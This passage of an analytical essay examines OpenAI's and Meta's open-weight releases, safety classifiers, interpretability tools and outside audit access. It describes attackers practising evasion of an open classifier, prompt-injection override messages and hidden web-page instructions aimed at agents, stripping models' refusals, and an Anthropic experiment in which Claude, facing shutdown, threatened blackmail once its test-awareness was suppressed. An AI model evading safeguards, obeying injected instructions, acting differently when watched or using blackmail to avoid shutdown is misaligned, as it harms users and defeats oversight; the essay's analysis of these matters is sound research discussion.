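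Judging releases by marginal risk also lets the least cautious developer set the baseline for everyone else. After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, other companies could more easily argue that their own releases would add no risk. By September 2026, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader in Mozilla's comparison, so this standard would now allow far stronger releases than gpt-oss.

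AI Frontiers objects to this pattern, which it calls "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Otherwise, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies and won't be able to inspect it.

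As AI Frontiers pointed out, there was little firm evidence in August 2025 that open models were making catastrophes more likely. OpenAI's finding about Astra a year later greatly strengthens the case for caution in cybersecurity, although OpenAI benefits commercially from caution. The complaint about dependence on a few companies is still a good one, and better safety tests can't address it.

### A classifier that reads the rules

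In October 2025 OpenAI turned gpt-oss into a safety classifier. Ordinary classifiers are trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, but not on the rules behind the labels. When the rules change, someone has to collect new examples and train the classifier again.

gpt-oss-safeguard reads the rules every time it checks something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum's staff write a policy in plain language. For each post, their software sends the model both the policy and the post, and the model reasons in writing about how the policy applies before it gives a label. The staff decide what to do with the label, and they can read the reasoning if it looks wrong. If they later decide to allow cheating in single-player games, they edit the policy, and the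 model applies the new version to the next post.

The classifier comes in the same two sizes as gpt-oss and has the same licence. OpenAI trained it without extra biology or cybersecurity data, and so decided that the earlier risk study covered it too.

#### Accuracy

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the classifier with GPT-5, the original gpt-oss and Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally.

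| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. A model gets credit for a text only if it labels that text correctly under every policy it was given. With seven policies, a model that was right 90% of the time on each, with independent errors, would score about 48%. The other two columns are F1 scores, which fall both when a classifier misses bad content and when it flags harmless content.

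The smaller classifier roughly matches GPT-5 on the first test, even though it runs on a laptop. But OpenAI wrote the policies and chose the correct labels for that test, and its training methods may have suited them. On ToxicChat, a public test built from real users' questions to a chatbot, GPT-5 did slightly better. OpenAI acknowledges that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so a large platform with a stable policy may be better off training its own.

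#### Cost

Reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of compute. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the messages that need a closer look. Suppose a platform gets a million messages a day, the fast classifier uses one unit of compute per message, and the reasoning model uses 100. Sending everything to the reasoning model would take 100 million units a day. If the fast classifier passes on only 2% of the messages, the total falls to 3 million. But any harmful messages the fast classifier misses never reach the reasoning model.

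OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same labels as human experts. It now uses the tool to check images and videos as they are generated, and to review answers about biology and self-harm. It often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. This gives OpenAI a good reason to want outsiders to help improve the safeguard, and users of the open version may find problems that also affect the internal one.

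### ROOST, Discord and the teen policies

OpenAI developed the release over several months with ROOST, a nonprofit that provides open-source safety tools for online platforms. ROOST helped work out what developers needed, tested the model and helped write the documentation. On launch day it opened a community where people could share results and advice. The chat platform Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro took part in early testing.

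This partnership is more substantial than only publishing code, and it gave OpenAI feedback from professional content moderators.

A classifier that follows written rules isn't much use to a developer who doesn't know what to write. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, covering six topics:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals
- dangerous challenges
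- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods

Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, and everyone.ai contributed to the policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says the policies also work with other reasoning models, so a developer can use them without running an OpenAI model. Everyone.ai has since written its own policy on teenagers relying too heavily on AI, a small sign that outsiders are adding to the collection.

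### Does publishing a classifier help attackers?

In *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, objects that attackers who have gpt-oss-safeguard's weights can practise evading it in private, using software to try hundreds of thousands of messages until one gets through. Nolan notes that tricks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, so the release could weaken safeguards even at companies that don't use gpt-oss-safeguard. Businesses that install the classifier might also feel safer than they are.

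Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepts that publication may cause some harm at first, but expects it to produce defences that are hard to bypass, because more people can find and fix the weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that secrecy protects much. He and his colleagues had happened upon a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He thinks a public classifier is still useful against less determined people.

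Both replies are reasonable, but they apply to different users. Mavroudis's argument works only if somebody fixes the weaknesses and the people running the classifier install the new version. OpenAI can update Safety Reasoner overnight, while a small company may run the October 2025 weights for years. Trager's argument is enough for a forum that mostly deals with spam and insults. It is much less reassuring for a service that must keep people from getting help with a biological weapon, because one determined attacker could be enough.

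Each company writes its own policy and can keep it private, which gives some protection because attackers don't know exactly which rules they need to get around. But they may not need to know the rules if they can persuade the model to ignore them. One of OpenAI's tests used user messages written to override the model's instructions. The original gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time and the classifier built on it 73%. For the smaller models, the figures were 64% and 51%. OpenAI considers this less important for a classifier because users aren't supposed to chat with it, but users write the posts it classifies and can put instructions in them.

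John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, warned that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it may settle on one company's idea of safety too early. This concern applies more to the ready-made teen policies than to the classifier, whose main selling point is that it can follow anybody's rules.

### Evidence of use

OpenAI named AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake as early partners for gpt-oss. In its posts about gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI names organisations that tested the classifier but doesn't say how many use it on a live service. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the classifier changed what another AI developer did before a release.

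Size probably limits how far the larger versions spread. Among models on Hugging Face whose size is known, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. The 20-billion-parameter versions should therefore spread more easily, although OpenAI's risk study focuses mostly on the larger ones.

In August 2026, OpenAI used the larger gpt-oss model to measure the speed of its own chip, and reported the results in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. An open model is convenient for this because other chip companies can run the same model on their own hardware.

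### Caution or commerce?

OpenAI kept a better version, or a fuller one, of almost everything it gave away.

| Release | What outsiders got | What OpenAI kept |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Weights, software and the risk study | Training data, the hostile versions and its stronger models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Weights and documentation | Safety Reasoner |
| Teen policies | Policies on six topics | Its full internal policies |
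| Privacy Filter | Weights | The fine-tuned version that it uses itself |

This is close to what selective openness predicts, and OpenAI asked for help in return. Besides working with ROOST, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss, and promised to publish a set of tests based on their findings. Safety explains why OpenAI withheld the hostile versions, but not obviously why it withheld the better privacy filter, although a version tuned to OpenAI's own data might be of little use to anyone else.

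The classifier is a better example of a complement than gpt-oss is. But it checks text from any model, including Claude and Kimi K3, so it also makes OpenAI's competitors more useful. Nolan suggests a commercial reason to accept that. In July 2025 OpenAI trailed Anthropic in the business market, 25% to 32%, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for strong safeguards, which include classifiers that Anthropic doesn't release. A free classifier would make those safeguards less of an advantage for Claude.

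Concern for safety explains the risk study better than it explains the classifier. In the study, OpenAI gave other developers a method for testing their own open models and reported that its own data filtering had achieved little. OpenAI offered the method only as guidance, though if a government made such studies compulsory, their cost could keep small developers from releasing anything.

We may learn more about OpenAI's motives from o3, whose weights it hasn't released. OpenAI judged o3 below its High capability threshold in 2025, and people can now download much stronger models, so releasing o3's weights would appear to pass both tests that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. The release might still be unsafe. Wallace and colleagues removed o3's refusals but didn't train it to be as dangerous as possible, so they didn't measure how much harm it could do. OpenAI may also be protecting its training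 methods, as Anthropic may be with its retired Claude models. OpenAI could check the safety reason with its published method, by putting o3 and Kimi K3 through the same hostile training.

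## Meta: from open Llama to one closed model and one open model

From July 2023 to April 2025, Meta let anyone download its best finished language models, the Llama series. Since April 2026 it has kept its best model closed. Over those years it also moved from well behind OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly level with them, so its record is a good test of the idea that trailing labs openly release the kind of model that leading labs sell.

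### Why Meta gave Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for open weights in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. One reason he gave was that Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, did not sell access to models. Releasing Llama therefore didn't undercut its revenue "like it does for closed providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

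Zuckerberg's other main reason was fear of depending on a rival. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he didn't want another company to have the same control over Meta's AI. Meta could have avoided this by training its own model and keeping it closed, but he thought a model that only Meta used would fall behind, because outsiders would write their tools and tune their chips for other models. He also thought the field was so competitive that giving away any one model would help rivals very little.

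In the letter, Zuckerberg said he expected Llama to become the most advanced model in the industry from 2025, and he did not suggest that Meta would then stop sharing it. But in a podcast interview in April 2024, he had said that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. Meta therefore had a safety exception before it had a plan to sell models.

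### Safeguards for other people's servers

Once people had downloaded Llama, Meta couldn't filter the messages they sent to the model. Meta could only offer a good filter and hope they installed it.

Meta began releasing free safety tools in December 2023 with a collection called Purple Llama. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. The first release contained the classifier Llama Guard and tests of whether a model wrote insecure code or helped with cyberattacks.

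Meta made the first Llama Guard by further training a small Llama 2 model on about 14,000 labelled examples. A company's software sends it each user's message, along with a list of forbidden categories such as violence or criminal planning. Llama Guard labels the message "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, names the category. It then checks the main model's reply in the same way. The company can change the list, but Llama Guard is most reliable on the categories it was trained on.

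Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 to protect agents, which read web pages and emails and then act on them. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as one to forward the user's files, and the agent may follow it. LlamaFirewall has a small classifier that detects such instructions, a larger model that checks the agent's reasoning to see whether the agent is still doing the user's task, and a scanner for security flaws in the code the agent writes. In Meta's tests on a public set of these attacks, the classifier and the larger model together cut the attacks' success rate from about 18% to under 2%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell by about five percentage points.

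These tools were complements to Llama, and they spread beyond Meta. MLCommons, an industry consortium, used Llama Guard to grade models' answers in its first safety benchmark in 2024, and Meta built the next Llama Guard around the consortium's list of hazards. But the tools mostly prevent accidents and embarrassment, since criminals can run Llama without them.

### How the policy changed

| Date | Model | Weights | Standing at the time |
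|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open | Close to the best closed models |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 (two smaller versions) | Open | A disappointment |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | In the top five |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | A much smaller model |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not released | Closer to the leaders |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Roughly level with the leaders |
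| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Best American open model, behind the best Chinese ones |

Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, was still in training when Meta announced it in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had postponed its release because engineers were struggling to make it enough of an improvement. AI Frontiers treats the delay as part of Meta's turn away from openness, but the model's disappointing performance could be the whole reason for it.

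The change in policy is clearer in Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter about "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. By then he had restarted Meta's AI work with new people. Meta had spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026).

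The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The concerns about releasing weights in Zuckerberg's letter could explain why Meta withheld them, but not why it at first let only selected partners build on the hosted model. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this restriction made Muse Spark even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg said on the day of the release that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

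In August, a few weeks after signing the open-weights letter, Meta released the small Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. In September, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and kept its August promise three days later by releasing Muse Spark Open. By then, it had two better models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

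Wang then said Meta's new policy was to generally keep the weights of its strongest models to itself, for reasons of "both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

### Why close the best model?

#### Catching up

Market position explains much of this record but not all of it, because Meta closed its best model before it had caught up with the leaders. Meta was about as close to them in July 2024, when it released the weights of Llama 3.1, as in April 2026, when it kept those of Muse Spark private. It was still behind in July 2026, when Muse Spark 1.1 trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships on one coding measure, according to Fortune (2026).

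By then, Meta's business plan had changed. Meta now offers Muse Wonder to developers through a paid service and to subscribers of its programming tool, according to *Muse Wonder* (2026). Zuckerberg's argument that openness doesn't reduce Meta's sales is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. His argument about dependence is weaker too, because a company with its own frontier model doesn't need Apple's or OpenAI's permission, whether or not it publishes the weights.

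Most of the sales Meta is protecting may be in the future. Patience judged in October that Meta made no money directly from either of its new models and had no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell them through. He also thought Muse Spark Open would be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for Muse Wonder; a company that cared only about those sales might not have released the open model.

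The licence for Muse Spark Open is better evidence that Meta is thinking about revenue. A company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to offer the model in its products (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Other open developers use similar terms to get a share of the income when cloud companies resell their models. Llama's licence set the limit at 700 million monthly users, which affected only a few very large companies.

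#### The cost of training

In an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026, *Muse Wonder*), Zuckerberg recalled deciding to spend "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before he had seen the new models. That cost alone is no reason to keep the weights, even if closed models look like the obvious way to recover some of it, because the money is spent however Meta releases the model. If advertising can pay for a model that Meta gives away, a more expensive model only increases the amount Meta gives away.

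Cost matters more to the decision to train the next model. Shareholders may accept spending 1% of profits on a free model but object to spending half. In August 2025, AI Frontiers warned that only companies with large profits from other businesses could afford to give frontier models away, and that even they might not do so for long.

#### Helping competitors

In 2024 Zuckerberg thought that rivals would gain little from a copy of Llama. In his 10 August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Meta released Muse Spark 1.2's weights 66 days after that essay, when the model was no longer its best. The interval may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with Meta wanting to use up its lead before sharing the model.

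A closed model can also hurt competitors if it is cheap. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most similar models, and that Zuckerberg criticised other labs' "very high margins". Advertising income lets Meta charge prices that would hurt a company that relies on model sales. It can therefore pressure OpenAI and Anthropic without giving them its weights.

#### Danger

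Zuckerberg's August essay makes the safety explanation harder to believe. He argued that "the most dangerous scenario" was for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He reasoned that if everyone had an AI that was superhumanly good at computer security, defenders would repair every system, whereas one person who had it alone could break into almost anything. On biological weapons, he noted that there were few precedents and proposed changing course if harmful cases began to appear.

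Meta can hold this position and still withhold Muse Wonder's weights, because it lets the public use the model as a service. But the position gives Meta little reason to fear releasing the weights. Someone who wants to wait for harmful cases before acting on biological risk would need a more specific reason to withhold them now, such as a test showing that Muse Wonder can do something dangerous that Muse Spark Open can't.

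European law may be another motive. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, and Constantin observes that this exemption favours Meta's split between open and closed models. This explanation fits Muse Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence, but fits Muse Spark Open badly because its licence limits commercial use.

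### Why October and not April?

In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), a later and more capable model than the one it had withheld in April. If Meta withheld the earlier weights for safety reasons, something other than the model's raw ability must have made a release acceptable by October.

One difference is that Meta trained the open version further to resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the documentation that Lambert quotes. Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point, a small loss that Meta accepted for safety. It is doubtful how much protection the training provides, since removing a model's refusals takes few resources and Meta recommends software for training the model further. Meta reported strong safeguards, but its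 announcement doesn't mention testing them with the kind of hostile training that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta's independent directors would start approving the safety criteria for releases and reviewing whether each model met them. Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its safety framework. This is an improvement on 2025, when Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against that framework. The directors' independence is limited, though, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

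The biggest difference was probably what other companies had released. In April, Muse Spark ranked just behind three closed models, so its weights would probably have been the most capable that anyone could download. By October, Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, were public and stronger than Muse Spark Open, according to Lambert. By the marginal-risk standard OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss, releasing Muse Spark Open therefore added almost no danger.

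Much of the commercial value of keeping the weights secret had also disappeared, because customers could already download a better model. The timing slightly favours the commercial explanation. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. On 10 August Meta said it would release its own weights within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), but it released them only once it had Muse Wonder to sell. The extra safety training could account for some of that wait.

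Meta also had reasons to release an open model. Wang said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so Muse Spark Open could attract many users even though it is not the best. Seven hosting companies offered it on the first day. They can sell access to a model they didn't pay to train, though the larger ones will need an agreement with Meta.

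### Did the safety tools continue?

Meta kept releasing safety tools at first as it moved to closed models. In September 2025, after Zuckerberg's letter about superintelligence, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released free tests of how well models help defenders investigate attacks. But Meta had no closed flagship model yet, and its best-known safeguards, Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall, date from the Llama years.

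When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it advised users to add guardrails suited to their purpose but didn't announce a new classifier. Users can still install Llama Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A new classifier would be especially useful to hosting companies. Most people can't run a model with 816 billion parameters at home, so much of its traffic will pass through a few of these companies, which could filter it.

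Since April, Meta's most visible contributions to safety have been test results, including the July report in which it ran Anthropic's Petri on its own model and three competitors. Unlike Llama Guard, which helped people run a model safely, these results help people judge one. A company that filters its best model on its own servers has less need for outsiders to have good filters. Even so, the lack of a launch-day safety tool is weak evidence that Meta has stopped making such tools.

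### How the predictions fared

Meta did not stay as open after it caught up, and if it had, that would have been the strongest evidence against the laggard explanation. It kept releasing one model, but it could no longer have sold that model for much. The explanation does need one correction, because Meta closed its models when it began planning to sell them, some months before it caught up.

The complements explanation fits the Llama years well, but if it is right, we would expect Meta to release fewer free safeguards now. Standard-setting fits Wang's hope for American open models better than it fits the safety tools, since Meta adopted MLCommons' list of hazards instead of insisting on its own. Sincere concern for safety is consistent with the extra training and the new role for directors, but it is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, in which the chief danger is that labs will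 share too little.

So far, commercial interest and caution have supported the same releases, because Meta's market position and the strength of other companies' open models changed together. They could support different decisions about Muse Wonder. If Meta fell behind its closed rivals while no open model could match Muse Wonder's dangerous abilities, Meta would have a commercial reason to release the weights and a safety reason to withhold them. If a Chinese open model overtook Muse Wonder on those abilities while customers were still paying for Muse Wonder, Meta would have little safety reason to withhold the weights, but it would still want to protect its revenue.

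## Interpretability tools that need someone's open weights

Unlike Petri, interpretability tools require access to a model's weights. Anthropic has released several of these tools but no weights, so outsiders run them on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number often responds to several unrelated subjects. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

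A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes an activation x and computes a longer list of features, f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns in training, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = Vf + c

Each column of V is a pattern that belongs to one feature, and f says how much of each pattern to add. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make this total as small as possible:

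‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second part charges a price, λ, for every feature that isn't zero.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation exactly by adding 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or by using 5 of the third alone. If λ is 1, the penalty is 2 for using two features and 1 for using one, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope this feature matches one concept.

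To find out what a feature means, researchers look at the text that activates it. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 responds to phrases about online fraud, such as "Nigerian Prince". Researchers can also strengthen a feature and watch the model's behaviour change. When they strengthen Gemma's pirate features, it answers a question about its preferences by praising plunder.

All of this requires access to a model's activations. Researchers must record billions of them to train the autoencoder, feed it new ones to analyse a particular answer, and change them inside the running model to test what a feature does. A closed service normally returns only the finished text. An autoencoder trained on Gemma doesn't help with Claude, because each model learns its own patterns.

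### Gemma Scope

This research can be expensive even with access to a model's weights. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cost of training autoencoders had limited research outside the large companies, and that outsiders found it hard to build on earlier work with proprietary models. The team at Google DeepMind therefore trained a full set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and published it under a licence that allows commercial use.

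The set covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It has more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features, though many features probably overlap. Training took over a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Recording the activations at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 terabytes of storage, which would be a serious obstacle for most university groups.

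The autoencoders use a stricter version of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a result of 0.4 becomes 0 and a result of 2 stays at 2. Each autoencoder learns a separate threshold for every feature.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended the tools to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat-tuned versions. This required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Google DeepMind wanted to cover the larger models because some behaviour appears only at that scale.

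According to Google DeepMind, researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination, uncover secrets stored in a model, and train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used the second Gemma Scope to examine how fine-tuning changes a model internally. This work does not let outsiders examine the internals of Gemini, whose weights remain closed.

The tools also have known faults. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features, and that researchers disagree on how to measure their quality. They ask outsiders to test the tools against simpler methods. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team adds that it has "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools. Google may therefore have given up little by sharing them, but it still paid for a large release after its own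 interest had declined.

### Anthropic's methods, other companies' models

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that draws a graph of the steps a model took towards an answer (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). It uses transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict the output of one of the model's processing steps instead of rebuilding their own input. This lets researchers follow how features in one layer activate features in a later one.

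Anthropic demonstrated the software on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Google supplied both the Gemma weights and the transcoders that Anthropic used to graph the model, which came from the Gemma Scope project. Google later used an Anthropic design, the cross-layer transcoder, which follows a computation through several layers at once. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

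Others have kept the software going. Neuronpedia, a website where people can try interpretability tools, now uses it to trace Gemma 3 and reports that it also supports transcoders trained by Meta researchers.

Anthropic released two more methods in 2026. One, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately. Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and released the code and versions trained for several open models.

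In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. When Claude has to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the pattern for "spider" appears before Claude answers "8". If researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changes to "6".

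Anthropic published the core code for the lens. Within days, Neuronpedia was offering versions for 36 open models.

| Release | Date | Method from | Models outsiders could study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Google | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters |
| Circuit tracing | May 2025 | Anthropic | Small Gemma and Llama models at first |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters |
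| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Anthropic | Several open models |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | Anthropic | 36 open models, up to 70 billion parameters |

### What outsiders can't check

One of Anthropic's experiments shows what people without access to a model's weights can miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in its activations before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

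Anyone with access to Sonnet 4.5 could confirm that it behaves well in this scenario, but checking whether it does so partly because it suspects a test requires access to its activations. The same limit applies to Meta's Petri results, in which Claude Opus 4.8 got the best possible score on blackmail.

Anthropic sent Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, an advance draft of its global workspace paper and invited him to review it. Nanda (2026) reports in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that he and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, one of Alibaba's open models. They also made a new finding, that Chinese phrases meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared inside Qwen when it read ambiguous sentences.

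The replication is good evidence that the method works on more than one model. It can't confirm Anthropic's measurements of Claude, and Nanda cautions that some results should differ because Qwen is a weaker model. He also doubts part of the blackmail experiment, because suppressing the pattern for "fake" may stop the model from saying the word, and that alone could change what it does next. With Claude's weights, he could have looked for a way to separate the two effects.

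Outsiders are no longer limited to tiny models. Nanda's team tried the lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight data-centre chips and seemed to work reasonably well. A well-funded university group could probably do something similar with Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. That would teach the group about a powerful model, but not about the one whose developer made the claim.

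Companies may stop publishing the weights this work depends on, and governments may restrict them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". If Anthropic's warnings about Chinese AI led to restrictions on those models, outsiders would have fewer strong models to test Anthropic's methods on.

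### Are tests through a service enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which is the ability to send a model messages and read its replies. Auditors can't try every possible message, so they can miss rare failures, and developers can train a model to pass a known test, as they could with Petri.

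White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users according to their politics. An auditor with only black-box access can try many conversations and perhaps find no flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the activations reveal which side the user is on. If they don't, the auditor has stronger reason to think that the model won't adjust its answers. Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that don't appear in normal use, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

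*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly disagrees. It treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, and points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and show how the system would behave in practice. Evidence from inside a model can also mislead. Anthropic admits its natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, including phrases that weren't in the text the model had read.

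Black-box tests are enough to show that a model does something bad, but they are much weaker when a model behaves well and the auditor needs to know why. On a coding test that gives models a chance to do damage, such as deleting important files, Anthropic's method found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never said so. In ordinary use by customers who had agreed to share their data, the figure was under 1%.

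### Supervised access

Auditors can examine a model's internals without the developer publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a research interface that runs an auditor's tools on the developer's machines and returns only the results. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing would add protection. Casper and colleagues think these measures could make a leak about as unlikely as one through the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

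Security is still a problem because some internal measurements could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) match different kinds of access to risks such as theft and tampering, and then to safeguards. They argue that the lack of shared standards leads developers to restrict access and leaves evaluators without enough information.

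*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. It suggests that the deepest level, which includes white-box access, might suit models that are much more capable than their predecessors, or cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the meaning of "appropriate" is open to dispute.

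*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that outside access to model internals was "currently highly limited" and depended on the developer's discretion. Governments have had more success getting to test models early. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and Souly and colleagues tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 for the institute before release. But they studied the model's behavior rather than its activations.

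Early access is a poor substitute for weights that anyone can inspect, because a company can end it without giving a reason. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic didn't explain the decision. OpenAI had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

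Anthropic has tried a looser kind of outside scrutiny. Before the July paper came out, one of its researchers exchanged several rounds of questions with the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) report in a collection of commentaries that Anthropic changed the paper partly in response. The exchange was closer to peer review than to an audit, because Anthropic kept control of the experiments on Claude.

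### Checking the predictions

The complements explanation fits Anthropic poorly, since Claude's customers can't use Anthropic's tools on Claude. It fits Google a little better, because Gemma Scope makes Gemma more useful to researchers, but Google gives Gemma away too.

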